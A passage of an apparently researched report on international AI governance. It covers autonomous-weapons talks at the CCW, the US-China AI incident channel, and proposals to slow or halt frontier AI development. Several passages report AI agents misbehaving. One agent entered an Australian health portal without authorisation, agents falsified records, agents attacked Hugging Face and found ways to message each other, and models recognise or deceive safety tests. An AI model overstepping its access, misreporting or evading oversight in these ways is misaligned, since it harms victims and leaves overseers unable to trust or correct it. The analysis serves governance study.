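Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians dragged out the talks in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Russia refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States was willing to work on a document but did not want to commit itself to a binding one. It is unknown whether the United States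 would have blocked "negotiate" by itself, because Russia's objections meant that it never had to decide.

Europe was less united than the October vote suggests. The Guardian reported that European states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. This seems to oversimplify France's position. Its delegate said in September that France could accept a mandate to negotiate, and during the conference France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.

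### The understandings between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were arguing over disputed text. The next day, Bessent gave two different accounts of what the two leaders had agreed about military AI. In one, quoted by The Straits Times, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, the rule covered only the start of a "major military operation".

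The second version would require very little, since a general who orders an offensive is involved in a major operation even if every drone in it then chooses its own targets. The first version would cover individual strikes, but "involved" might still mean only approving a list of targets. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so there is no text to show which version the two leaders meant or whether China would describe it the same way. VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who warned that unless states define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

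According to the Guardian account, American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but still hesitated over a binding treaty. Nobody could be caught breaking the understanding, so it is best seen as a political signal. It may help officials in both countries discuss the subject, and it gives an American or Chinese officer something to cite when objecting to a badly supervised system.

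In an earlier, narrower and clearer understanding, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American laboratory Sandia, calls this the most significant result of an otherwise modest dialogue. This understanding also has no inspections, but they are less necessary because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither gains much if the other's machines might start one.

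Conventional weapons differ from nuclear ones because a faster weapon can win a battle. At a summit on military AI in Spain, the United States and China both declined to support a non-binding statement on responsible use. Only 35 of the 85 states there signed, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. BTW Media reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". The nuclear statement is therefore weak evidence that the same two countries would accept limits on drones.

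### Whether existing law is enough

The rules of humanitarian law that protect civilians already apply whatever weapon an attacker uses. Russia argues that these rules are sufficient, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control over them.

The case for this view is stronger than its best-known supporter might suggest. A machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, and one that can recognise a tank may be more discriminating than an artillery shell. India, which has much less interest than Russia in blocking progress in the CCW, also warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for rules that can keep pace with it. A treaty that specified safe designs in 2028 might be out of date by 2032. An army willing to break the existing rule against attacking civilians would probably also break a new rule about software.

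Supporters of a treaty reply that the general rules do not specify how long a weapon may search, over what area, or how much the person who launches it must know. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, adds that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for unlawful killings. If a munition mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the operator can blame the machine for choosing the target, while the programmer can blame the operator for launching it. Austria fears that, without a treaty, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

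A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Türkiye has not joined that treaty, and it formally stated in September that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. The experts also did not agree on when a state must repeat the review after changing a weapon, which both France and the United States said was unresolved. This matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because a software update can change how they choose targets, so a weapon may behave differently after lawyers have approved it.

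Existing law seems to establish adequately that a massacre by drone is a crime, but not what an army must do to prevent one. That is an argument for more specific rules. Some of them could be non-binding at first, as the United States prefers, though a government can drop such a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Why compliance would be hard to see

Suppose two armies sign a treaty requiring a person to approve every strike on a human target. Each army has 10,000 drones that ask an operator for confirmation before attacking. An engineer can remove that step with a software update, without changing how the drones look. Satellites can photograph the large data centre needed to train a frontier model, but this update requires almost nothing they could photograph.

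The timing of a violation makes the problem worse, because restraint in the repeated game described earlier lasted only if each side could discover cheating soon enough to respond. An army could obey this treaty through ten years of peace and send out the update on the first night of a war, and there would be no violation to find before then.

In den Bosch's test helps a little, because inspectors would have to establish only whether a drone can attack without approval, not whether it did so on a particular day. But they would still have to read or test its software, and Türkiye has said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Other states would surely say the same, since an enemy who knows how a drone recognises targets can learn to deceive it. The test also covers any drone with an automatic mode, even if the army uses that mode only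 in emergencies, so a strict limit would affect a great many weapons.

After an attack, investigators could sometimes find evidence of whether a human approved it. If a drone keeps striking new targets after jamming has cut its radio link, nobody can be approving those targets. An army could also keep a secure record of each human approval to show investigators when someone alleges a violation, but it could refuse to hand the record over. A News points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

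The American proposal that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice is useful but modest, because the exchange could show that an army has sensible written procedures but not that it follows them in combat. A treaty on these weapons would therefore depend mainly on armies' own reasons for obeying it, the stigma of being caught breaking it, and its supporters' willingness to keep to it when an enemy doesn't.

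### Lasers, landmines and a treaty without the main powers

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations and no single state could block them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree on such a treaty in 15 months. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the subject between forums, partly because the countries with the most advanced weapons might not follow.

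In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. China, Russia and the United States eventually joined, and no army is known to have used such weapons on any scale. The ban succeeded without inspections and under the same consensus rule that produced the weak mandate of November 2026, so the rule alone cannot explain the later failure. The difference is that the laser ban required armies to give up very little. Hardly any had fielded blinding lasers or depended on them, and the protocol still let armies use lasers to measure distances and disable an enemy's sensors.

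Anti-personnel landmines were already in wide use when their opponents lost patience with the CCW and negotiated a ban outside it. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty and destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, but China, Russia, India and the United States never joined. The treaty still influenced some countries outside it. The United States restricted its own use of mines for long periods, though its policy changed between presidents and it supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024.

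Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and had come to feel threatened by it. Russia had never accepted the ban and had laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. After holding for more than two decades among states that saw little need for mines, the ban began to fail when governments expected to fight an enemy that used them.

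Autonomous weapons are more like landmines than blinding lasers, because armies are already buying them and they could be especially valuable to a small country facing a large army, as the states that left the mine treaty do. They are also easier to hide than mines, which stay in the ground for investigators to find. A treaty without the United States, Russia and perhaps China would probably not restrain those countries in a major war. But it could slow the spread of such weapons to armed groups and criminals by making it harder for companies to sell them openly. The UN human rights office raised the danger of such a spread before the conference.

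The ICRC proposes two bans. The one on unpredictable weapons could attract the major powers, as the laser protocol did, because armies already have their own reasons to avoid such weapons. The hard part would be agreeing which weapons are unpredictable. The ban on weapons that target people would save more lives if states complied, but they would have to give up weapons that work. Finland or Poland might sign it while they felt secure and withdraw when the threat at their border returned.

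## The US-China incident channel and the wider talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a line to warn each other of dangerous incidents. By early December neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, what would justify a warning or what the sender would have to disclose.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi first agreed to start an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By September the plan also covered accidents.

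After the two leaders met again in Washington, each government published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the fact sheet the White House released late on 25 September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports the Chinese foreign ministry's account, published the next day, which included AI in an eight-point consensus.

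| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI) | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

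The two versions differ in little besides the name, but that difference could affect what the channel covers. If Congress narrowed the legal definition of SI, an American official might decide that an accident with an ordinary model was not an SI incident, while Chinese officials expected to hear about it.

### An exchange inside the trade talks

The first exchange took place before the leaders met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held it during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it in New York, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reprinted. The Chinese commerce ministry correctly called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, although diplomats from the two countries had met separately on AI in May 2024.

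One advantage of this setting is that Bessent and He Lifeng speak for their leaders and meet often, so the dialogue doesn't depend on two bureaucracies agreeing on a date. But they also negotiate tariffs, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the AI talks could collapse too. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested keeping difficult subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. The governments have instead given both subjects to many of the same people.

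Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. In prepared remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted the two countries to exchange testing practices and methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about how far their interests coincide. He did not explain in the speech how the channel would work.

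It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November but were still settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, in a caption to an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The Chinese commerce ministry took only six days to publicise the first meeting of the new US-China Board of Trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The lack of an announcement about the AI round is some evidence that it slipped, though the two governments may have met quietly. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gave officials another chance.

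### A notification, step by step

*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), from the small news site EconoTimes, reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A warning is only one step in a longer process, and an Australian case shows which steps take the most time.

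On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Unlike the incidents at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, this one clearly crossed a national border. But Australia is an American ally and has no part in the US-China channel, so the incident doesn't show how the United States and China would handle a similar breach of a Chinese ministry's portal.

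1. Detection. Somebody has to notice. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August it made the discovery. The victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did in July, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings.

2. Report to the home government. OpenAI would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

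3. Judgement of severity. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, and the Medicare breach would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. By that standard the same breach might go unreported.

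4. Attribution. Officials have to establish whose system did it and whether anyone ordered it. Investigators at the Chinese ministry might see only an intruder working through rented servers. The developer would have the records that could explain the intrusion, and in July OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs.

5. Warning. A useful message would identify the affected systems, the dates, any data taken and whether the agent was still active. It would also have to be believable. An American spy agency could describe a failed operation as a runaway agent, and Chinese officials know this. Washington might have to send technical records as proof, but these could reveal what the model can do.

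6. Response. The developer stops the agent, the victim repairs the weakness, and both look for anything left behind. The government that received the warning also has to decide against retaliating.

A faster channel between governments would have shortened only the fifth step. In the Australian case, at least six weeks passed before OpenAI had anything to report, and it took another 10 to 40 days for the Australian government to hear. Better monitoring by the developer would have saved the most time, and it doesn't require a foreign government's agreement.

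### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and decode. In June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link. They used a teleprinter line rather than a telephone because written messages left less room for mistakes and gave the reader time to think. Operators tested it around the clock. American and Soviet leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967, so that each side would understand what the other's navy was doing in the Mediterranean.

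The 1963 agreement specified cables and equipment but not what the two leaders had to tell each other. A separate agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The vagueness of the September texts does not by itself rule out a working channel, since Washington and Moscow also built their line before agreeing which incidents they had to report. But the 1963 agreement did at least settle where the line ran and who maintained it.

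China's record with such links is discouraging. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and by its account Beijing declined. China's objection is that answering quickly can make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. An AI channel might avoid this objection if it dealt with accidents, but probably not if it was used to discuss cyberattacks that one side had ordered.

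### The health regulations and their record in 2020

The International Health Regulations of 2005 legally require nearly every country to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). A government has 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may well spread abroad, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Each country has a contact point that must be reachable at all times. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

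Under a similar test for AI, officials might consider whether the harm was serious, whether the model's behaviour was unexpected, whether it affected systems abroad, and whether other developers' models were likely to have the same fault. The Medicare breach would meet at least the second and third criteria, so officials would have to report it even before they knew how serious it was. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI discovered the breach, the Australian government would have heard between 4 August and 3 September, at least a week earlier than it did.

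The regulations worked badly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked Beijing about the cases on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new virus before the first genome became public on 11 January, and Chinese officials did not confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but many governments still did little during February.

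Local officials did not report bad news to their superiors despite a legal deadline, and other governments failed to act on an alarm. Reporting can also harm the country or company that does it. When South African scientists announced the omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI developer that reports an incident may likewise face lawsuits, lost customers or new export restrictions.

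The WHO's right to ask questions did help, because Beijing had to respond to something already public. The US-China channel has no third party with that right. The two governments could partly replace it by promising to answer each other's questions within a fixed time, even if the answer is only that they are still investigating.

The hotline and the health regulations suit different kinds of AI incident.

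| Incident | Better model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven cyberattack is disabling a power grid | Hotline | The victim may retaliate within hours |
| An AI fault affects nuclear command systems | Hotline | Leaders must know at once that nobody ordered it |
| An agent entered a foreign health portal weeks ago | Health regulations | The victim needs details more than speed |
| A downloadable model has a dangerous flaw | Health regulations | People in many countries run copies |
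| Models from several developers deceive the same safety test | Health regulations | The pattern appears only when somebody compares reports |

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. Most of the 2026 incidents were less urgent. A channel reserved for emergencies might go unused for years, but leaders would soon start to ignore one that sent them every minor intrusion. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions. The staff could handle ordinary reports and pass on the few that might start a conflict.

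### Safety work that rivals can share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices raises the question of what American experts can tell Chinese ones without helping them build stronger models. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider whether joint research might advance harmful capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do damage. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

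One shared protocol could be a common form for reporting incidents. It might record the model's permissions, which safeguards failed and how people noticed the failure. This would let engineers in both countries recognise the same failure, while revealing almost nothing about how to train a better model. The Hugging Face attack, for example, could have produced a useful warning that agents meant to work alone may find a way to exchange messages. A Chinese developer could check for this without learning how OpenAI trained its models.

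Testing methods are harder to separate from capabilities. Testers need questions about pathogens to find out whether a model could help someone make one, and a good set reveals some of the obstacles a weapon-maker would have to overcome. Testers also use special prompts and software tools to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Officials could exchange the general design of a test, its scoring rules and common testing mistakes while keeping the dangerous questions and the best tools to themselves. But if they held back too much, Chinese and American scores would not be comparable.

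Research on making models obey instructions has a similar problem. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A method that makes a model more controllable usually makes it more useful, to armies as well as hospitals. Bucknall and colleagues' distinction therefore works better for protocols than for much of the research that seems needed to address loss of control.

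American and Chinese testers could start cautiously by each running the same harmless test on the same open, downloadable model and comparing the results. If their scores differed, they would learn something about their methods without either side showing the other a secret model. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and the same is surely true of shared research.

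### The UN panel, the UN dialogue and the summits

A channel between the United States and China does not help Australia, or any other third country, when a foreign AI agent enters its systems. Wider forums exist, but none can force a developer to do anything.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States cast one of the two votes against. The members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. These reports can give governments without their own AI experts a common account of the evidence, and Beijing may find them harder to dismiss than a report from an American company. But the panel cannot inspect a laboratory, demand a developer's records or prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

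The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, and scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, so countries without frontier models can complain about incidents that affect them. This suits China better than the United States, because China prefers to work through the UN. The Dialogue has many participants and cannot make binding rules, so it is more likely to reveal governments' views than to influence developers.

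The AI summits that began at Bletchley are smaller and more flexible. The host chooses the theme and can invite companies as well as governments. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including one from China, made written safety promises. But a summit has no permanent staff to check such promises, and a new host may change the theme. At Paris in February 2025, the emphasis moved towards economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

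Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. The summit gives officials a date to work towards, though it could not impose a treaty on Washington or Beijing. A group of willing countries could use it to adopt a common form for reporting incidents and a list of contact officers, and let the United States and China join later. As the Australian case shows, a country whose hospitals or ministries are affected by an incident needs to know whom to call at a foreign developer.

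### Do talks build habits or replace action?

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. They have some stake in the idea, because they work at the Institute for Security and Technology, which promotes its own crisis communications system. The argument is still sensible, because officials who have already met know whom to call and what the other side means by a word such as "incident". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

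Contact between the two armed forces offers a partial comparison. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and that another, on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Both met despite quarrels over chips and trade. But the militaries' planned memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. So regular meetings can survive bad relations but still go on for a long time without producing the intended document.

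The objection to the talks is that they let governments look responsible while avoiding harder decisions. Trump agreed to the channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails. Abiri, in his Caixin essay, thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, wants a pause in advanced AI development and says it cannot wait until 2027.

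This objection is weaker because there is little sign that the talks displaced a law or treaty that was otherwise likely to pass, since Trump opposed such rules before the dialogue began. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, ending the talks would remove a modest protection without replacing it. The objection would become stronger if Congress came close to passing a reporting law and the administration cited the channel as a reason not to pass it.

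The claim that talks build habits is also unproven. The May 2024 meeting did not lead to another for more than two years, and the round planned for November 2026 may not have taken place on time. The United States and China could start by naming their contact officers and exchanging a test message every month, which would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. If they have not done this by the Geneva summit, it will be hard to argue that the dialogue is preparing them for a crisis.

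## Proposed limits on the most capable systems

The talks between Washington and Beijing would not stop anyone from building a more dangerous model. Researchers, campaigners and one leading developer have proposed limits that might, ranging from a short list of banned behaviours to a halt that could last for decades. A limit's trigger matters as much as its strictness, because it largely determines whether the leading or the trailing country has more reason to refuse.

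### Red lines

A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that states agree never to allow. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on a set of red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and so has the Chinese developer Z.ai. The idea has support among experts and companies in the United States and China, but the signatures don't bind any government, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a list.

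The organisers leave the wording to diplomats and scientists but give examples, two of which concern loss of control. One would forbid AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The other would forbid systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost meaningful control of them.

In both examples, the rule's effect depends heavily on its wording. A company that tells its model to help design the next one has explicitly authorised it, so the rule on self-improvement would still permit the practice that now worries some developers most. The shutdown rule might forbid any powerful open model, because nobody can switch off copies running on other people's computers. Such a ban would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, although the rule mentions neither country.

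### A treaty that waits for danger

In 2025 an opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed that Trump and Xi sign a conditional treaty. The treaty would restrict AI development only if models came too close to causing a global threat such as loss of control. A network of government AI safety institutes, which China would join, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate.

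Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years and someone who expects it in thirty could both sign this treaty, since the sceptic would not expect its limits to apply for a long time. The difficult bargaining would come later, if the institutes announced that the best American model had reached the threshold. The US government would then have to stop its leading company just as the technology became most valuable, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached the same level.

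The United States would then have a strong reason to dispute the test result. It might also have good grounds, because models can recognise when someone is testing them. Governments could agree on the tests in advance and set the threshold well below the point of real danger, which would leave time for arguments. But a lower threshold would make the limits apply sooner, so the treaty would appeal less to sceptics.

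### Pacing

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter called for preparations so that developers could slow down if necessary. *America First*, a newsletter essay by an opponent of an immediate global slowdown, accepts that the case for building the tools for a slowdown before anyone needs them is strong. It mainly doubts global cooperation, and cites the World Trade Organization as an example of how badly a large international body can work.

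In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for an immediate slowdown. He argued that one was needed because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement), and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, which he offered as a worry rather than a calculated estimate.

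Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can, so he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
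2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles. The newspaper objects that nobody outside a data centre can see how quickly a model is improving its successor, whereas satellites can count missiles.

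In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation with both a speed limit and broader pacing. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### How Washington and Beijing responded

Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate while the United States holds it back. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay urged Washington to tighten chip controls and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad.

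Trump rejected the slowdown within two days. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The next day he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

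The administration nevertheless adopted, or came close to adopting, other parts of the plan. Amodei notes in his sequel that the voluntary White House accord of 29 September recommended steps similar to embedding evaluators. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The administration may have had its own reasons for both measures, but it moved towards outside scrutiny and tighter controls on China without requiring American developers to slow down.

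The state-run Global Times responded more harshly than China's foreign ministry, which complained of fearmongering. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions", The Korea Times reports. The same weekend, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan. Chinese officials and state media thus objected mainly to containment, while sharing some of the worry about AI itself. It is unknown whether Beijing would accept a slowdown without the chip controls, because Amodei did not offer one.

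### A halt enforced through chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

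The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The ban would also cover new runs the size of some that have already taken place, such as the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

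No one could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate, the cluster reaches 10²² operations in about 18 days but needs almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

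The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, but Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. Members could impose sanctions on a country that refused to join and, as a last resort, disrupt its AI projects.

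Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their argument depends on a high estimate of the danger. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they think a short pause might not be long enough to solve the technical problem. A reader who accepts both claims has good reason to consider drastic limits, but one who puts the danger at one in ten thousand will probably think the plan gives up too much.

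### An international agency

More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. Such an agency could set common tests, inspect developers and tell governments when someone had broken a rule those governments had already agreed, but it would not necessarily impose limits itself. The organisers of the red lines campaign suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model.

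The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly make them. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose, and each can veto action in the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same arrangement would inspect countries such as Brazil thoroughly but leave the most dangerous American and Chinese models uninspected. To be useful against loss of control, it would need access to the United States and China, which are the countries best able to refuse it.

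### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would let the United States and China have advanced AI without racing for it. They would merge the staff and knowledge of a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, then direct both governments' AI investment to the new laboratory. They argue that a promise to share models would not be enough, because either country could keep its best one secret. The laboratory would produce one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the model roughly equally, since a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

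This proposal is generous to the follower, so the leader has the most to lose. The United States would have to give a military rival access to its best models and a large share of its chips, although current American policy is to deny China both. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every other developer, including any secret national project, or the two countries would start racing again. It could pursue safety more carefully than two rivals would, but it could move very slowly only if governments limited everyone else.

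### Sabotage instead of an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that states can restrain one another without a formal agreement. If a government sees that a rival is close to building AI that could secure lasting dominance, it has a powerful reason to intervene. It could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb a data centre. Each side knows the other can do this, so neither makes an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

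The idea has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require trust. Large data centres offer many targets because they depend on power lines, cooling and thousands of employees, and a government can threaten these centres without anyone's permission.

A software breakthrough is harder to detect than a nuclear missile launch, which is visible within minutes, because it may produce no sign that outsiders can see. If a rival's spies learn of a model only after it is finished, the developer may already have copies elsewhere, in which case destroying a data centre would achieve little.

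There is also no obvious threshold for attacking. Suppose a government thinks permanent defeat would be four times as bad as the conflict an attack would start, and that the attack would certainly work. It should attack once it puts the chance of defeat above 25%. But if its spies can only narrow the chance to between 10% and 40%, it may attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one. A country that wants to avoid an attack would have to show its rival what it is building, which requires some of the same openness as a treaty.

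An attack could also start a war. Goldstein and Salib call it "hotly contested" whether a country could disable its rival's AI by force without a full-scale war. The South China Morning Post article also warns that mutual sabotage could escalate. A secret cyberattack is less provocative than a bomb, but it is less certain to work, and the victim may not know who did it or what would make the attacks stop.

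Even if the threat of sabotage deterred every deliberate bid for dominance, it would do little to prevent accidents. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a threat from Beijing could not have deterred them. Sabotage might even make an accident more likely if it damaged the software that monitors a model. It works better as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, as in MIRI's draft, where governments would at least have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation.

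### Who pays for each proposal

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must join | Cost to the leader | Cost to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | A banned behaviour or use | At least the states with frontier developers | Reaches banned capabilities first | May have to stop releasing open models |
| Conditional treaty | Test results close to a danger threshold | The United States and China, then others | Has to stop first | Has to stop later, at the same level |
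| Amodei's plan | None; the steps begin now | American developers, then other democracies, then China | Slower releases | Slower progress under continued chip controls |
| MIRI's draft | Training above a set number of operations, or banned research | Eventually every state | Gives up its chance to extend its lead | Cannot train a match for the leader's largest existing models |
| International agency | Whatever rules states give it | At least the United States and China | Exposes its most valuable secrets | Exposes its secrets and perhaps its weaknesses |
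| Joint laboratory | None; it begins when the laboratory opens | The United States and China | Shares its best models and its chips | Relies on a laboratory it only partly controls |

### Would a limit keep the follower behind?

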